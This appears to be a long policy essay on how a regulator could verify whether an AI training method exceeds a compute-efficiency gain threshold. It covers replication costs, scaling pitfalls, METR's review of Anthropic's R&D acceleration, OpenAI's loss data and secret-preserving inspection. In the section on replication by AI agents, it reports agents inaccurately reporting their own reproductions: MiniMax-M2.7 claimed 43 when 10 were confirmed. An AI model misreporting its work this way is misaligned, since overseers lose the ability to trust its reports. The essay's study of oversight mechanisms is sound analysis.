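At 1e21 FLOP, a national regulator could afford any of these plans. Thirty checks a year under the fourth plan would cost $3 million in chip time, plus staff costs. At 1e24 FLOP, even the plan that uses smaller runs to predict settings would cost $22 million per result and occupy 10,000 H100s for a month. An inspector at that scale would be carrying out some of the largest training runs that the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues allows.

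H100 rental prices depend on the contract. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October an index of actual transactions stood at 2.74 dollars an hour, while the median advertised price was 3.53. One-year contracts were cheaper, at 2.35 dollars in March 2026, up from 1.70 the previous October, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Using any of these recent prices would change the totals by about a fifth at most. Availability could be the bigger difficulty. The price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026, so an authority that needed a quick check then might have had to own its chips.

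Replicators would often have to spend more than the inventors did. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated from the original papers how much computation each had taken. All the experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4e19 FLOP in total, which would cost about $80 at the November price. About half of the 36 needed no more hardware than eight H100s, and about half needed no more computation than training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. These estimates leave out failed attempts and much of the later work showing that a method still helped in larger models, which is the evidence a regulator would care about most.

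The requirements are growing quickly. Barnett found that total computation grew 2.53-fold a year among innovations that took more than a negligible amount, while the hardware used for all the innovations grew 2.14-fold. Computing power per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of repeating a typical paper's experiments roughly doubled annually. If the trend continues, the median innovation of 2028 will take 1e24 FLOP, and repeating its published experiments once will cost about 2 million dollars at the November price.

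### Why a small replication can miss a large gain

A run of 1e18 FLOP costs two dollars, so a regulator would be tempted to replicate everything at that size. The comparison of the transformer with the LSTM by Gundlach and colleagues shows the danger. They trained transformers of about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of about 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same text, tuned the learning rate of both in the same way, and fitted a curve to the lowest loss that each type reached at each level of compute. They first subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest fell as a power of compute, C:

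remaining loss = a × C^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two curves equal gives the gain at each level of LSTM compute, with k as a constant:

f(C) = k × C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ k × C^0.28

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the gain by 10^0.28, or about 1.9. The gains of 7.9 and 29 mentioned earlier, at remaining losses of 3.4 and 2.5, fit this pattern because an LSTM needs about a hundred times as much compute to reach the lower loss.

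A replication would have detected the transformer's advantage, which was large even at the bottom of that range. But suppose a new method's gain grew at the same rate from a lower start of 0.6 at 1e18 FLOP, where it would be less compute-efficient than the baseline. Its gain would be about 1.1 at 1e19, 2.2 at 1e20 and 4.2 at 1e21. A replicator using two-dollar runs would correctly report that the method is worse than the baseline at the size tested. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of such algorithms but do not identify one.

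Measuring at several small scales and extending the line helps only if the line is straight. In 2020 the usual advice was to put most of any extra compute into a larger model. Researchers at DeepMind found in 2022 that the model and its training text should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained with it. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the gain from switching to the newer rule. It gives these values:

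| Compute under the older rule (FLOP) | Gain from the newer rule |
|---|---|
| 1e17 | 1.5 |
| 1e18 | 1.07 |
| 1e19 | 1.01 |
| 1e20 | 1.2 |
| 1e21 | 1.8 |
| 1e22 | 3.4 |

Someone who measured at only the three smallest scales would have seen the gain disappear and would probably have cleared the method. The values are illustrative, because they were calculated from a formula that assumes the newer rule is exactly right. Still, the change was one of the most important of its time, and it only divided the budget differently.

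Extrapolation also magnifies small errors. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the methods they considered from 2012 to 2023 had a combined gain of 3,360 at the compute levels of 2023. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent, while holding the loss measured at 1e16 FLOP fixed, moves that total to between 485 and 35,860. Relying only on small runs can also overstate a gain, as it would have for Muon, whose advantage shrank as models grew in the first Stanford study.

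### One change, two machines

Nine of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue took almost no computation to develop. Some of them perform the same mathematics more efficiently, so the trained model is identical and only the time or memory needed changes. Counting operations therefore misses these gains. A rule would have to count chip-hours to capture them, and the measured gain can then depend on the machine.

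In *AutoTuneBench*, Chen (2026) studied AI agents that speed up the software for running trained language models. This is a different task from training, but the results show how unstable time measurements can be. One change of settings cut the time for a task from 3,608 to 3,073 milliseconds on one machine, a speedup of 1.174. On another machine of the same hardware model, the same change gave a speedup of 1.0049 over that machine's own baseline. If a rule set the threshold at 1.1, a laboratory using the first machine would have a restricted result, but a laboratory using the second would not.

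Repeating the measurement on a single machine would not have revealed the problem. When Chen measured 53 programs again, the median difference was 0.6 percent and the largest was about 4 percent. Agreement this close could persuade an auditor that the figure was sound.

Chen also tried to reproduce published speedups for three pieces of chip-level code, using new implementations and different hardware. Only one of five comparisons came within 10 percent of the published figure. In the worst case, a published speedup of 1.26 times became a slowdown to 0.865 times the baseline speed. The standard code used as the baseline already contained the same kind of optimization, which left little to gain. A baseline recipe would therefore have to specify the software versions as well as the training settings.

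Counting operations avoids most of these difficulties and is probably the better choice for a legal limit. However, a rule based on operation counts would not cover innovations that save only time or memory, even if they made large training runs much more practical.

### Replication by AI agents

Retuning and reimplementation both take skilled labour, and AI agents can now do part of it. Salunkhe and colleagues gave four models 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. For each paper, they chose one result to reproduce and set a tolerance and a limit on chip time. When the authors had released code, data and trained weights, the best agent reproduced 41 percent of the results. The best rate was 27 percent when the agent had to train the model itself and 15 percent when it had to write the code from the paper. With H100s priced at 2 dollars an hour, an attempt cost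 12.21 dollars on average and a confirmed reproduction cost 66 dollars.

Those costs are low because the experiments were small. The largest allowance was 96 H100-hours, about a seventh of what one 1e21 FLOP run needs. In that group, the agents reproduced a result in 1 of 48 attempts.

The way the agents failed matters more for a gain threshold than how often they failed. Unsuccessful attempts used only 29 percent of their chip allowance on average. The most common error, in 63 of 400 attempts, was implementing the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. An agent that stops early or leaves a fault in its code will tend to measure a low gain, regardless of the method's true gain. The agents' own reports were also unreliable. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 reproductions, but the grader confirmed only 10 of its attempts, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported 19 and had 27 confirmed.

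Better agents would probably do better than this. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, and they note that recent models have nearly saturated CORE-Bench, an older test of rerunning released code. In 2025 Zhao and colleagues found that agents struggled to reproduce known training improvements from the NanoGPT speedrun, even with detailed descriptions, but by early 2026 AI systems were setting records in that contest. The system described in *Aster* (2026) cut the record, which had started at 45 minutes, from 96.8 seconds to 95.2. Two other AI systems had contributed improvements before it.

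Evidence on replication from scratch is patchier. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the best agent of early 2025 scored 21 percent on PaperBench, which asks agents to rebuild machine learning papers without the original code. On a subset of the papers, it scored 27 percent, compared with 41 percent for a human baseline. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026), attempts at the same test cost about 5 to 55 dollars per paper on average, depending on the system, with one chip and a 24-hour limit.

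The largest trial so far covered papers from ICML 2026, another leading conference. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants used coding agents to check 2,226 papers over 19 days. An automated judge found that at least one claim was verified in 51 percent of the papers and that 266 papers were fully reproduced. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. These were published papers whose authors wanted their claims to hold up. A regulator should be slow to restrict or clear a method based on a single agent's result.

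AI agents could make the labour of replication cheaper, but they would need the same training runs as human replicators, and chip time already made up 78 percent of the total cost in the experiments of Salunkhe and colleagues. Agents could still make it practical for a regulator to commission five independent implementations of a method and keep the best performer. That suits a search for a hidden gain, provided that someone then checks the winning code.

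### Why runs can refute a low gain but not confirm it

Suppose a team declares a gain of 1.15, and the rule fixes the baseline's compute at 1e21 FLOP. A replicator finds settings that let the new method reach the same loss with 8e20 FLOP. The gain is therefore at least 1.25, and the declared figure is too low. The only further work needed is a few repeat runs to rule out luck.

Now suppose the replicator's best attempt takes 8.7e20 FLOP. The gain is at least 1.15, but better settings may exist that the replicator did not try. If C is the baseline's compute and C′(s) is the compute the new method needs with settings s, the true gain is

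f = C ÷ (the smallest C′(s) over all settings s)

Each run gives C′(s) for one choice of s. Since C ÷ C′(s) is never greater than f, this sets a lower bound on f. More runs can raise that bound, but no finite number of them can set an upper bound, so the team cannot use them to prove that f is below 1.2, as the threshold requires.

Even the lower bound holds only if the baseline is frozen. If the rule allows further tuning of the baseline, a successful run is also inconclusive, because that tuning lowers the gain, as in the earlier example.

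Gundlach and colleagues discuss this difficulty under the heading "The Burden of Optimality". Their example is plain gradient descent, which researchers long thought inherently worse for training transformers than Adam, the optimizer from which AdamW derives. They cite a 2025 study by Srećković and colleagues that found only a very small difference with the right settings. Years of disappointing results had not shown the best that gradient descent could do.

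A random search does support a weaker conclusion. Let p be the share of settings, within some agreed range, that would reveal a gain above the threshold. The chance that n random tries miss all of them is

(1 − p)^n

If p is 5 percent, the chance that 20 tries all miss the gain is 0.95^20, or 0.36, so the search has a detection power of 64 percent. If deterrence requires catching a fifth of understated gains, as in the earlier example, the authority would have to re-measure 31 percent of declarations. Raising the detection power to 95 percent takes 59 tries, which cost about 121,000 dollars at 1e21 FLOP. If only 1 percent of settings reveal the gain, 20 tries find it 18 percent of the time, and reaching 95 percent takes 299 tries, which cost about 610,000 dollars.

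These figures depend on the assumption that good settings are as common for an understated method as for any other. A team that wants to understate its gain would prefer a method with rare good settings, which the team already knows. The search also covers only the agreed range. A search over learning rates, however long, would not find the version of Muon that holds the size of each weight matrix constant.

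A result of no gain can also mean that the replicator never tested the method. In one of Chen's comparisons, a software fault left the treatment switched off for a day, and the output looked like ordinary measurements. The protocol now stops a comparison unless the records show that the treatment reached the program. Anyone checking low gains would need a similar safeguard. Chen's system also sends any speedup above tenfold to a human for review, which is a sensible check for exaggerated gains but can't catch understated ones.

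### A tuning budget written into the rule

A rule could avoid the open-ended claim by defining the gain as the best result from a fixed procedure, which would specify the baseline recipe, the scales, the range of settings and the number of tries. A team would comply if the procedure gave a gain of less than 1.2. Another party could check this finite claim by following the same steps.

The learning-rate searches of Gundlach and colleagues come close to such a procedure. At each of 11 model widths, they tried eight learning rates. Each try used 5 percent as much text as a full run, so the eight together used 40 percent. They fitted a parabola to the eight losses, took its lowest point as the best rate, and used the results to predict the best rate for other sizes. At 1e21 FLOP, such a search would cost about 820 dollars per method. It tunes only the learning rate, however, and Gundlach and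 colleagues accept that better values for other settings could change their results considerably. Such short tries may also favour methods that learn quickly at the start.

A larger budget narrows the difference between the measured gain and the true one, but not always by enough. Ten tries were enough to bring the optimizers that Akhtar and colleagues tested within 1 percent of their best loss, but by Qiu and colleagues' conversion even 1 percent can correspond to about 18 percent of compute. A shortfall of that size in tuning the new method would make a true gain of 1.25 look like 1.06. (The two groups measured loss differently, so the comparison is rough.)

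Chance can also push an honest team's result over the threshold. By the same conversion, a 0.1 percent difference in loss is enough to raise a gain from 1.18 to 1.20. The best of 20 tries does well partly through luck, so the procedure should require rerunning the winning settings with new random starting values and using only those reruns for the result.

Choosing the range of settings is harder. A new method may have settings that no earlier method had, and the team that invented it knows best which values are worth trying. The team could suggest a range that leaves those values out. The rule could require the team to submit its own best settings as one of the tries, backed by a signed statement like the ones described above. That would not stop the team from looking for better settings after the measurement.

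The budget also has to be affordable at the scale that matters. Twenty tries per method at 1e24 FLOP would cost 82 million dollars, so in practice the rule would have to tune on small runs and predict the settings for large ones. Its results would then be definite only for the scales it covers, and a method like the hypothetical one above could still pass at 1e18 FLOP and exceed the threshold at 1e20.

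The tuning budget would have to grow as well. Companies that use a method seriously may tune it for months, and AI agents are reducing the work this takes. If the rule stayed at 20 tries while companies made 2,000, the official gain would fall further behind the real one. But with each increase in the budget, methods that had passed under the old one could exceed the threshold.

A single success is enough to refute a low gain, so a regulator could treat a result below the threshold as provisional and withdraw permission if anyone later demonstrated a higher gain against the same baseline. A team that had followed the procedure honestly would face no penalty, but the method would be restricted from then on. This would work reasonably well for a method still inside one company. If the method had been published, hundreds of laboratories might adopt it before anyone found the settings that produce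 the higher gain.

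## Two tests of company figures in 2026

Nobody has yet had to enforce a gain threshold, but in the autumn of 2026 two leading companies let outsiders examine figures on how fast their models were improving. Anthropic invited an evaluator to study internal data and interview staff. OpenAI published a series of loss figures and left outsiders to interpret them. Nobody outside either company repeated a training run, so both cases test the least demanding kind of check, reading the company's own records.

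### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic's evaluator was Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much AI contributed to any acceleration.

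Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. The work took about 27 person-weeks, or a little over half a year for one employee. That labor costs far less than the $4.1 million in chip time needed for a single pair of training runs at 1e24 FLOP.

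METR also saw metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model, according to a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, but that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received a chance to try the models, so it had to work with the scores Anthropic had recorded.

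Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The benchmark evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. In METR's main analysis, the scores of successive models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

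That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends heavily on which models analysts include and what shape of trend they fit. The table includes an earlier estimate that Mowshowitz cites and one from *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), in which a member of the forum LessWrong used an AI model to replot METR's public chart.

| Analysis | Estimated speedup |
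|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 |
| Earlier estimate, without the newest unreleased models | about 1.7 |
| A one-time jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a steeper trend | 1.63 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's range across alternative choices, such as how task difficulty is distributed | 1.1 to 2.9 |

According to Brinsa, METR said that most of its alternative assumptions about task difficulty fitted the data about equally well. It also suggested that the figure with all developers included might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

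On the trend that dprkay uses, the index rose by about 29 points a year in the later period, which implies about 15 points a year before. An exact doubling would have required about 30.5. The 1.5-point shortfall is smaller than the gap of 1.6 to 1.7 points between certain unreleased models and public ones with the same dates. dprkay infers from the shared dates that these are different versions of the same pretrained models, so scoring one version instead of the other could move the estimated ratio between the two rates a good part of the way to 2.

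The cause of the acceleration is also in dispute. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running LessWrong thread, later suggested that Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning after OpenAI did. OpenAI's progress on the public index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's sped up similarly in late 2025. METR agrees that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. But Anthropic withheld evidence that led METR to credit AI with most of the acceleration by October 2026, so outsiders can't judge between the two explanations.

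An index of general ability can also miss progress in a specialized model. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses Model 2, which Anthropic kept for internal use. It was only 1.5 points ahead on the index, about a month of progress, but improved much more on a test of whether it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mowshowitz guesses that the company deliberately left out many general skills because the model did not need them. A company could also leave out such skills to make its measured pace look slow.

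### When a commitment turns on a factor of 2

The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters because Anthropic had written a factor of 2 into its rules. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold in the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026. To meet the threshold, the company must observe or expect overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the speedup, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

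Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. Yet Anthropic also wrote in it that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

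Anthropic's public wording accurately described a figure of 1.97, and the company had some reason to think the true figure was lower. But readers will take "not yet" to mean that some distance remained, and 1.97 is only 1.5 percent below 2. No measurement of this kind is precise enough to show which side of 2 the company was on. If METR's later interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is treated as a rough bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true speedup exceeded 2 is about 35 to 55 percent.

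Careful readers reached different conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material, concluded that the company had already crossed it.

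Some of the disagreement may come from different baselines. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the August statement as comparing Anthropic's pace with what it would have been without AI, whereas METR compared it with the company's earlier pace. Suppose the pace doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase. Without AI, the company would have progressed at 1.2 times its old pace, so AI multiplied the pace by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.67. Anthropic could truthfully report that figure while METR reported a doubling. The policy uses the fastest earlier rate as its baseline, which may differ from the average rate METR used. Brinsa notes that a relatively slow stretch before late 2025 could make the later acceleration look larger than it was.

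A rule can't remove this uncertainty, but it can specify in advance who bears the risk of error. If a commitment applied to the best estimate, 1.97 would fall below a threshold of 2. If it applied to the top of the confidence interval, the estimate would have to be about 1.36 or lower, assuming the same relative uncertainty as in METR's main analysis, where the top of the interval is 1.47 times the estimate. A regulator using a gain threshold of 1.2 would face the same choice, but few useful methods might pass if the rule required that much certainty.

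### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the published assessment, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) therefore opens with an account of the redactions. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A table lists the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. The assessment adds that some redactions are hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information.

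Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". It had explained its general approach three weeks earlier in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Some safety information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gave evaluators deep access and let them publish their reasoning and conclusions. In September it had promised stronger outside assessment, and it had also signed a White House accord with a similar pledge.

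The company's explanation is plausible. A detailed account of why Anthropic's training had become more efficient would help its rivals do the same, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called on the industry to slow down. But the company also had a commercial reason to redact the details, particularly as it was preparing what could be the largest stock market listing ever. Readers can't tell which redactions prevented a dangerous leak and which protected an ordinary business advantage. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reports that METR said readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

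Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, still considers the central finding significant, although he lists the redactions and METR's limited access among its weaknesses. That judgment seems fair for a report meant to inform the public. A regulator deciding whether to forbid a method would need more evidence, since the company could challenge the decision and rivals could suspect favoritism. Unless inspectors had a technical way to measure a method without revealing it, the evidence would also be harder to publish, because it would consist largely of the method and its training logs.

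### A miscounted answer in the February report

METR had less access when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in May. That report, from February 2026, argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable model would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate.

Part of that evidence was a survey of Anthropic staff who used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing response to one question as a negative one, and a single answer can noticeably change the result of a small survey. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion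 if it had relied on this evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

An auditor can easily find a mistake like the miscount by comparing a summary with the underlying records, but only with access to those records. The report relied heavily on non-public material, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that material out of the published version.

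In informal Slack polls in the autumn, Anthropic employees said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. People can do individual tasks much faster while the company as a whole still waits for training runs to finish, or finds that most of its extra experiments yield nothing.

### Thirteen models and a private test set

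The loss figures Pachocki published for OpenAI look more like a measurement of training efficiency than Anthropic's index does. They cover 13 models trained since GPT-3.5, all scored on the same private text, which OpenAI took from its own code and kept out of training. As Kaplan describes the accompanying proposal for common limits, each company would commit not to cross a limit until it reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior.

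Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 a year after it. If OpenAI calculated the loss with natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2 percent a year and then about 14 percent. Nine months at the later rate would lower the loss by 0.117, compared with about 0.07 over the preceding three and a quarter years. Their fit leaves out an unreleased internal model that also appears on OpenAI's chart.

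The calculation is simple enough for anyone with the 13 published values to repeat. It is harder to tell whether the change in slope reflects better training methods.

A change of tokenizer could account for some of it. If a new tokenizer cuts the same code into 10 percent more tokens, the average loss per token falls by about 9 percent even though the model predicts the code no better. On a loss of 1, that would be a drop of 0.09, or about seven months of progress at the faster rate. A tokenizer that produced fewer, longer tokens would make the improvement look smaller. Measuring loss per character avoids the problem, but to convert from loss per token, an outsider would need to know how many tokens each model's tokenizer produced.

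A test set taken from one company's code is also narrow. An unusually easy passage largely cancels out in a comparison because it helps every model, but greater similarity to one model's training data does not. OpenAI might have trained its newer models on more code in the same style, or the test set might contain code written by earlier models and so resemble text in the later models' training data. The loss would then fall faster on this set than on other text. There is good reason to keep the set private, since developers could train on a public one, but outsiders then cannot check for such overlaps.

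In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong member gw (2026) offers a more mundane explanation. OpenAI, gw argues, failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then solved the problem. The company's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That date is close to the break in the fitted line. By gw's estimate, the model behind OpenAI's later results came another five or six months after Spud. Outsiders usually put the largest training runs at three to four months, so OpenAI would have had time for one or more bigger runs. The steep slope would then come from OpenAI catching up on old research and using computing power it already had.

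gw does not claim to have proved this but considers it the hypothesis to beat, and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out. It deserves serious attention because it requires no sudden burst of discoveries. It would also make the slope a poor guide to the coming year, since a company can use up a backlog only once.

Other measures do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis that METR published on December 5 to explain the difference. Models may differ in how well they use several tokens of output, so a large improvement in predicting the next token need not produce an equally large one on tasks. METR reviewed the note containing this hypothesis less thoroughly than its usual reports.

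Ability can also rise while loss stays the same, as the comparison of GPT-4o with o1 showed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the reasoning model o3 scored higher still, at 149, with roughly the same loss as GPT-4o, and attributes much of the improvement to reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would therefore encourage companies to get more ability from reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

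To check OpenAI's figures, an outsider would need the test set and access to the raw pretrained models, because reinforcement learning changes the versions that the company sells. Even after confirming all 13 losses exactly, the outsider would still need to know how much computation was used for each model to calculate how much more efficient training had become.

Suppose a new model reaches a loss that would have taken the old recipe 20 times the previous model's compute. The same loss could then reflect very different gains:

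| Compute used, relative to the previous model | Gain |
|---|---|
| 20 times | 1 |
| 10 times | 2 |
| 5 times | 4 |
| 2 times | 10 |

In the first row, the company paid for a larger run and made no progress in methods. Training compute figures would help distinguish gw's explanation from a real burst of discoveries, but the company would still have to show how the old recipe performed at larger scales. METR had seen compute data at Anthropic, so it could rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration there. The public had no comparable data for OpenAI.

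### From a company's pace to the gain of one method

METR's 1.9 and the sevenfold change in OpenAI's slope are ratios of speeds, whereas a compute-equivalent gain is a ratio of two amounts of computation. Cotra connects the two kinds of figure through what Anthropic calls compute multipliers, which are the gains from better algorithms and architectures. If raw compute keeps growing at its old rate, the multipliers must grow more than twice as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. Let s be the share of the original growth, on a logarithmic scale, that came from better methods, and let x be the factor by which improvement in methods speeds up. Then

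(1 − s) + s × x = 2, so x = 1 + 1/s

With s at two-thirds, x is 2.5, and with s at one-half, x is 3. Cotra's own estimate is about 2.5 to 3.

But this does not show whether any single method exceeded a threshold of 1.2. Eight changes with gains of 1.15 each would together cut the compute needed about threefold if they combined fully. Scher and colleagues took that as the historical trend for one year. Sixteen such changes would cut it more than ninefold, so a company could make two years of progress in one without declaring a restricted result. Data on overall progress could still help a regulator notice missing declarations. If a company's methods had become three times as efficient in a year but its declared gains multiplied to only 1.5, the regulator would have good reason to ask what produced the rest.

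Anthropic's case also shows that a company will let an evaluator see detailed internal records when it can control publication. It is weaker evidence of what a company would do under a legal threshold, because Anthropic had invited METR and could refuse requests, and no law would stop its research if METR arrived at 2.1. A company that could lose the right to use its best method would have more reason to refuse.

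Better access to records would not fix poor tuning either. METR could find a miscounted survey response and object to a misleading summary because the evidence was in Anthropic's files, but a team's files contain no evidence of a gain the team never looked for.

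## Measuring a method without revealing it

Someone who replicates a result normally has to learn the method, so the company that developed it could lose its lead. Replication also conflicts with the purpose of a rule that restricts efficiency research, which is to stop such methods from spreading. An inspectorate that collected every method above the threshold would hold the knowledge the rule was meant to contain. The conflict is greatest for the largest gains, because a regulator has the most reason both to check them and to keep the methods behind them secret.

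Anthropic's redactions protected its methods but left readers relying on METR's judgment. Ideally, an inspector would obtain a number that outsiders could trust without anyone outside the company learning the method.

### Why an idea is harder to protect than model weights

AI companies already guard the weights of their models, and the size of the weights makes this easier. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang estimate in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that one copy of the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model takes up about 810 gigabytes. Copying it over a connection of 100 megabits per second would take 18 hours, and the company could limit outgoing traffic or watch for the transfer. By contrast, some methods can be described in one sentence, which an inspector could remember without taking notes. One is normalizing before each block of the network instead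 of after it, for which Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 1.87.

Scher makes the same point about algorithmic secrets, which are hard to secure because they are often small pieces of knowledge. A company can't take an idea back once a rival knows it, and would struggle to prove theft because the rival could have had the idea independently. Stolen weights also lose value as better models appear, whereas a good training method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards.

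Even a hint about the method can help a competitor, who can stop searching in the wrong place after learning that a gain came from the optimizer and not from the data. Publishing the size of the gain also reveals something, because if an authority confirms that someone has halved the compute needed for training, everyone else knows that it is possible. The authority could reveal less by publishing only whether a result falls above or below the threshold.

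American law already keeps some ideas secret. Scher cites the Atomic Energy Act, which classifies nuclear weapons designs by default, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government forbid publication of patent applications that affect national security. A similar law could bind inspectors, but it could only punish a leak after it happened.

### Rerunning the method on the developer's premises

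The simplest precaution is to send the inspector to the developer, so that the method stays on site. The inspector brings the baseline recipe and a test set, watches the developer run both methods, and leaves with the results. Under managed access, the developer could keep the code closed and cover the screens, as long as the inspector still got the results. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access to data centers can often substitute for verification technology that does not exist yet.

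The inspector would see how many chips the developer used, how long they ran and what loss the model reached. An expert could infer more from memory use, which suggests the model's size, or from traffic between machines, which suggests how the developer divides work among them. Overheard conversations might reveal more than memory use or traffic would.

But the developer would control all the equipment. An inspector who can't read the code can't tell which program is running, or whether the reported loss comes from the model or from a file prepared in advance. A team that wanted to understate its gain could run last year's method and present it as the new one. The inspector's secret test set would prevent the team from preparing the loss in advance, but it would not reveal which method the team had run.

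A neutral site would remove some of these opportunities. Scher and Thiergart discuss rerunning part of a developer's declared work in a data center that all parties trust not to leak it, though they call such mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order". They are writing about limits on large training runs, but the same data center could be used to measure gains.

### How chemical inspectors protect business secrets

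The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has some of the most detailed rules on this problem. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit commercial plants that handle chemicals with possible military uses, and the plants' recipes and processes may be trade secrets. The treaty therefore requires inspectors to be as unintrusive as their task allows and to request only the information they need. Its confidentiality annex requires staff to sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and requires the director-general to investigate suspected breaches. It also sets up a commission to settle disputes between a state and the organization.

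The rules on managed access are most specific for challenge inspections, which one member state can demand at short notice at a site in another. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and ask the inspectors to choose a sample of buildings instead of entering all of them. It may also limit sample analysis to testing for listed chemicals and their breakdown products. The inspectors' analysis software has a blinded mode for this purpose, which compares a sample with a library of relevant chemicals and displays only the matches, so the inspectors don't see the plant's other ingredients. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it hides is unrelated to the suspected violation.

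Blinded analysis lets an inspector get an answer while the host keeps its method secret, but it suits a gain threshold less well than a chemical plant. A plant's secret is usually separate from the inspector's question, so the plant can hide its catalyst and still show that it makes no nerve agent. With a training method, the secret is what the inspector has to examine. The inspector also can't take a sample of a gain, and has to rely on the developer to demonstrate the method, which the developer can do badly.

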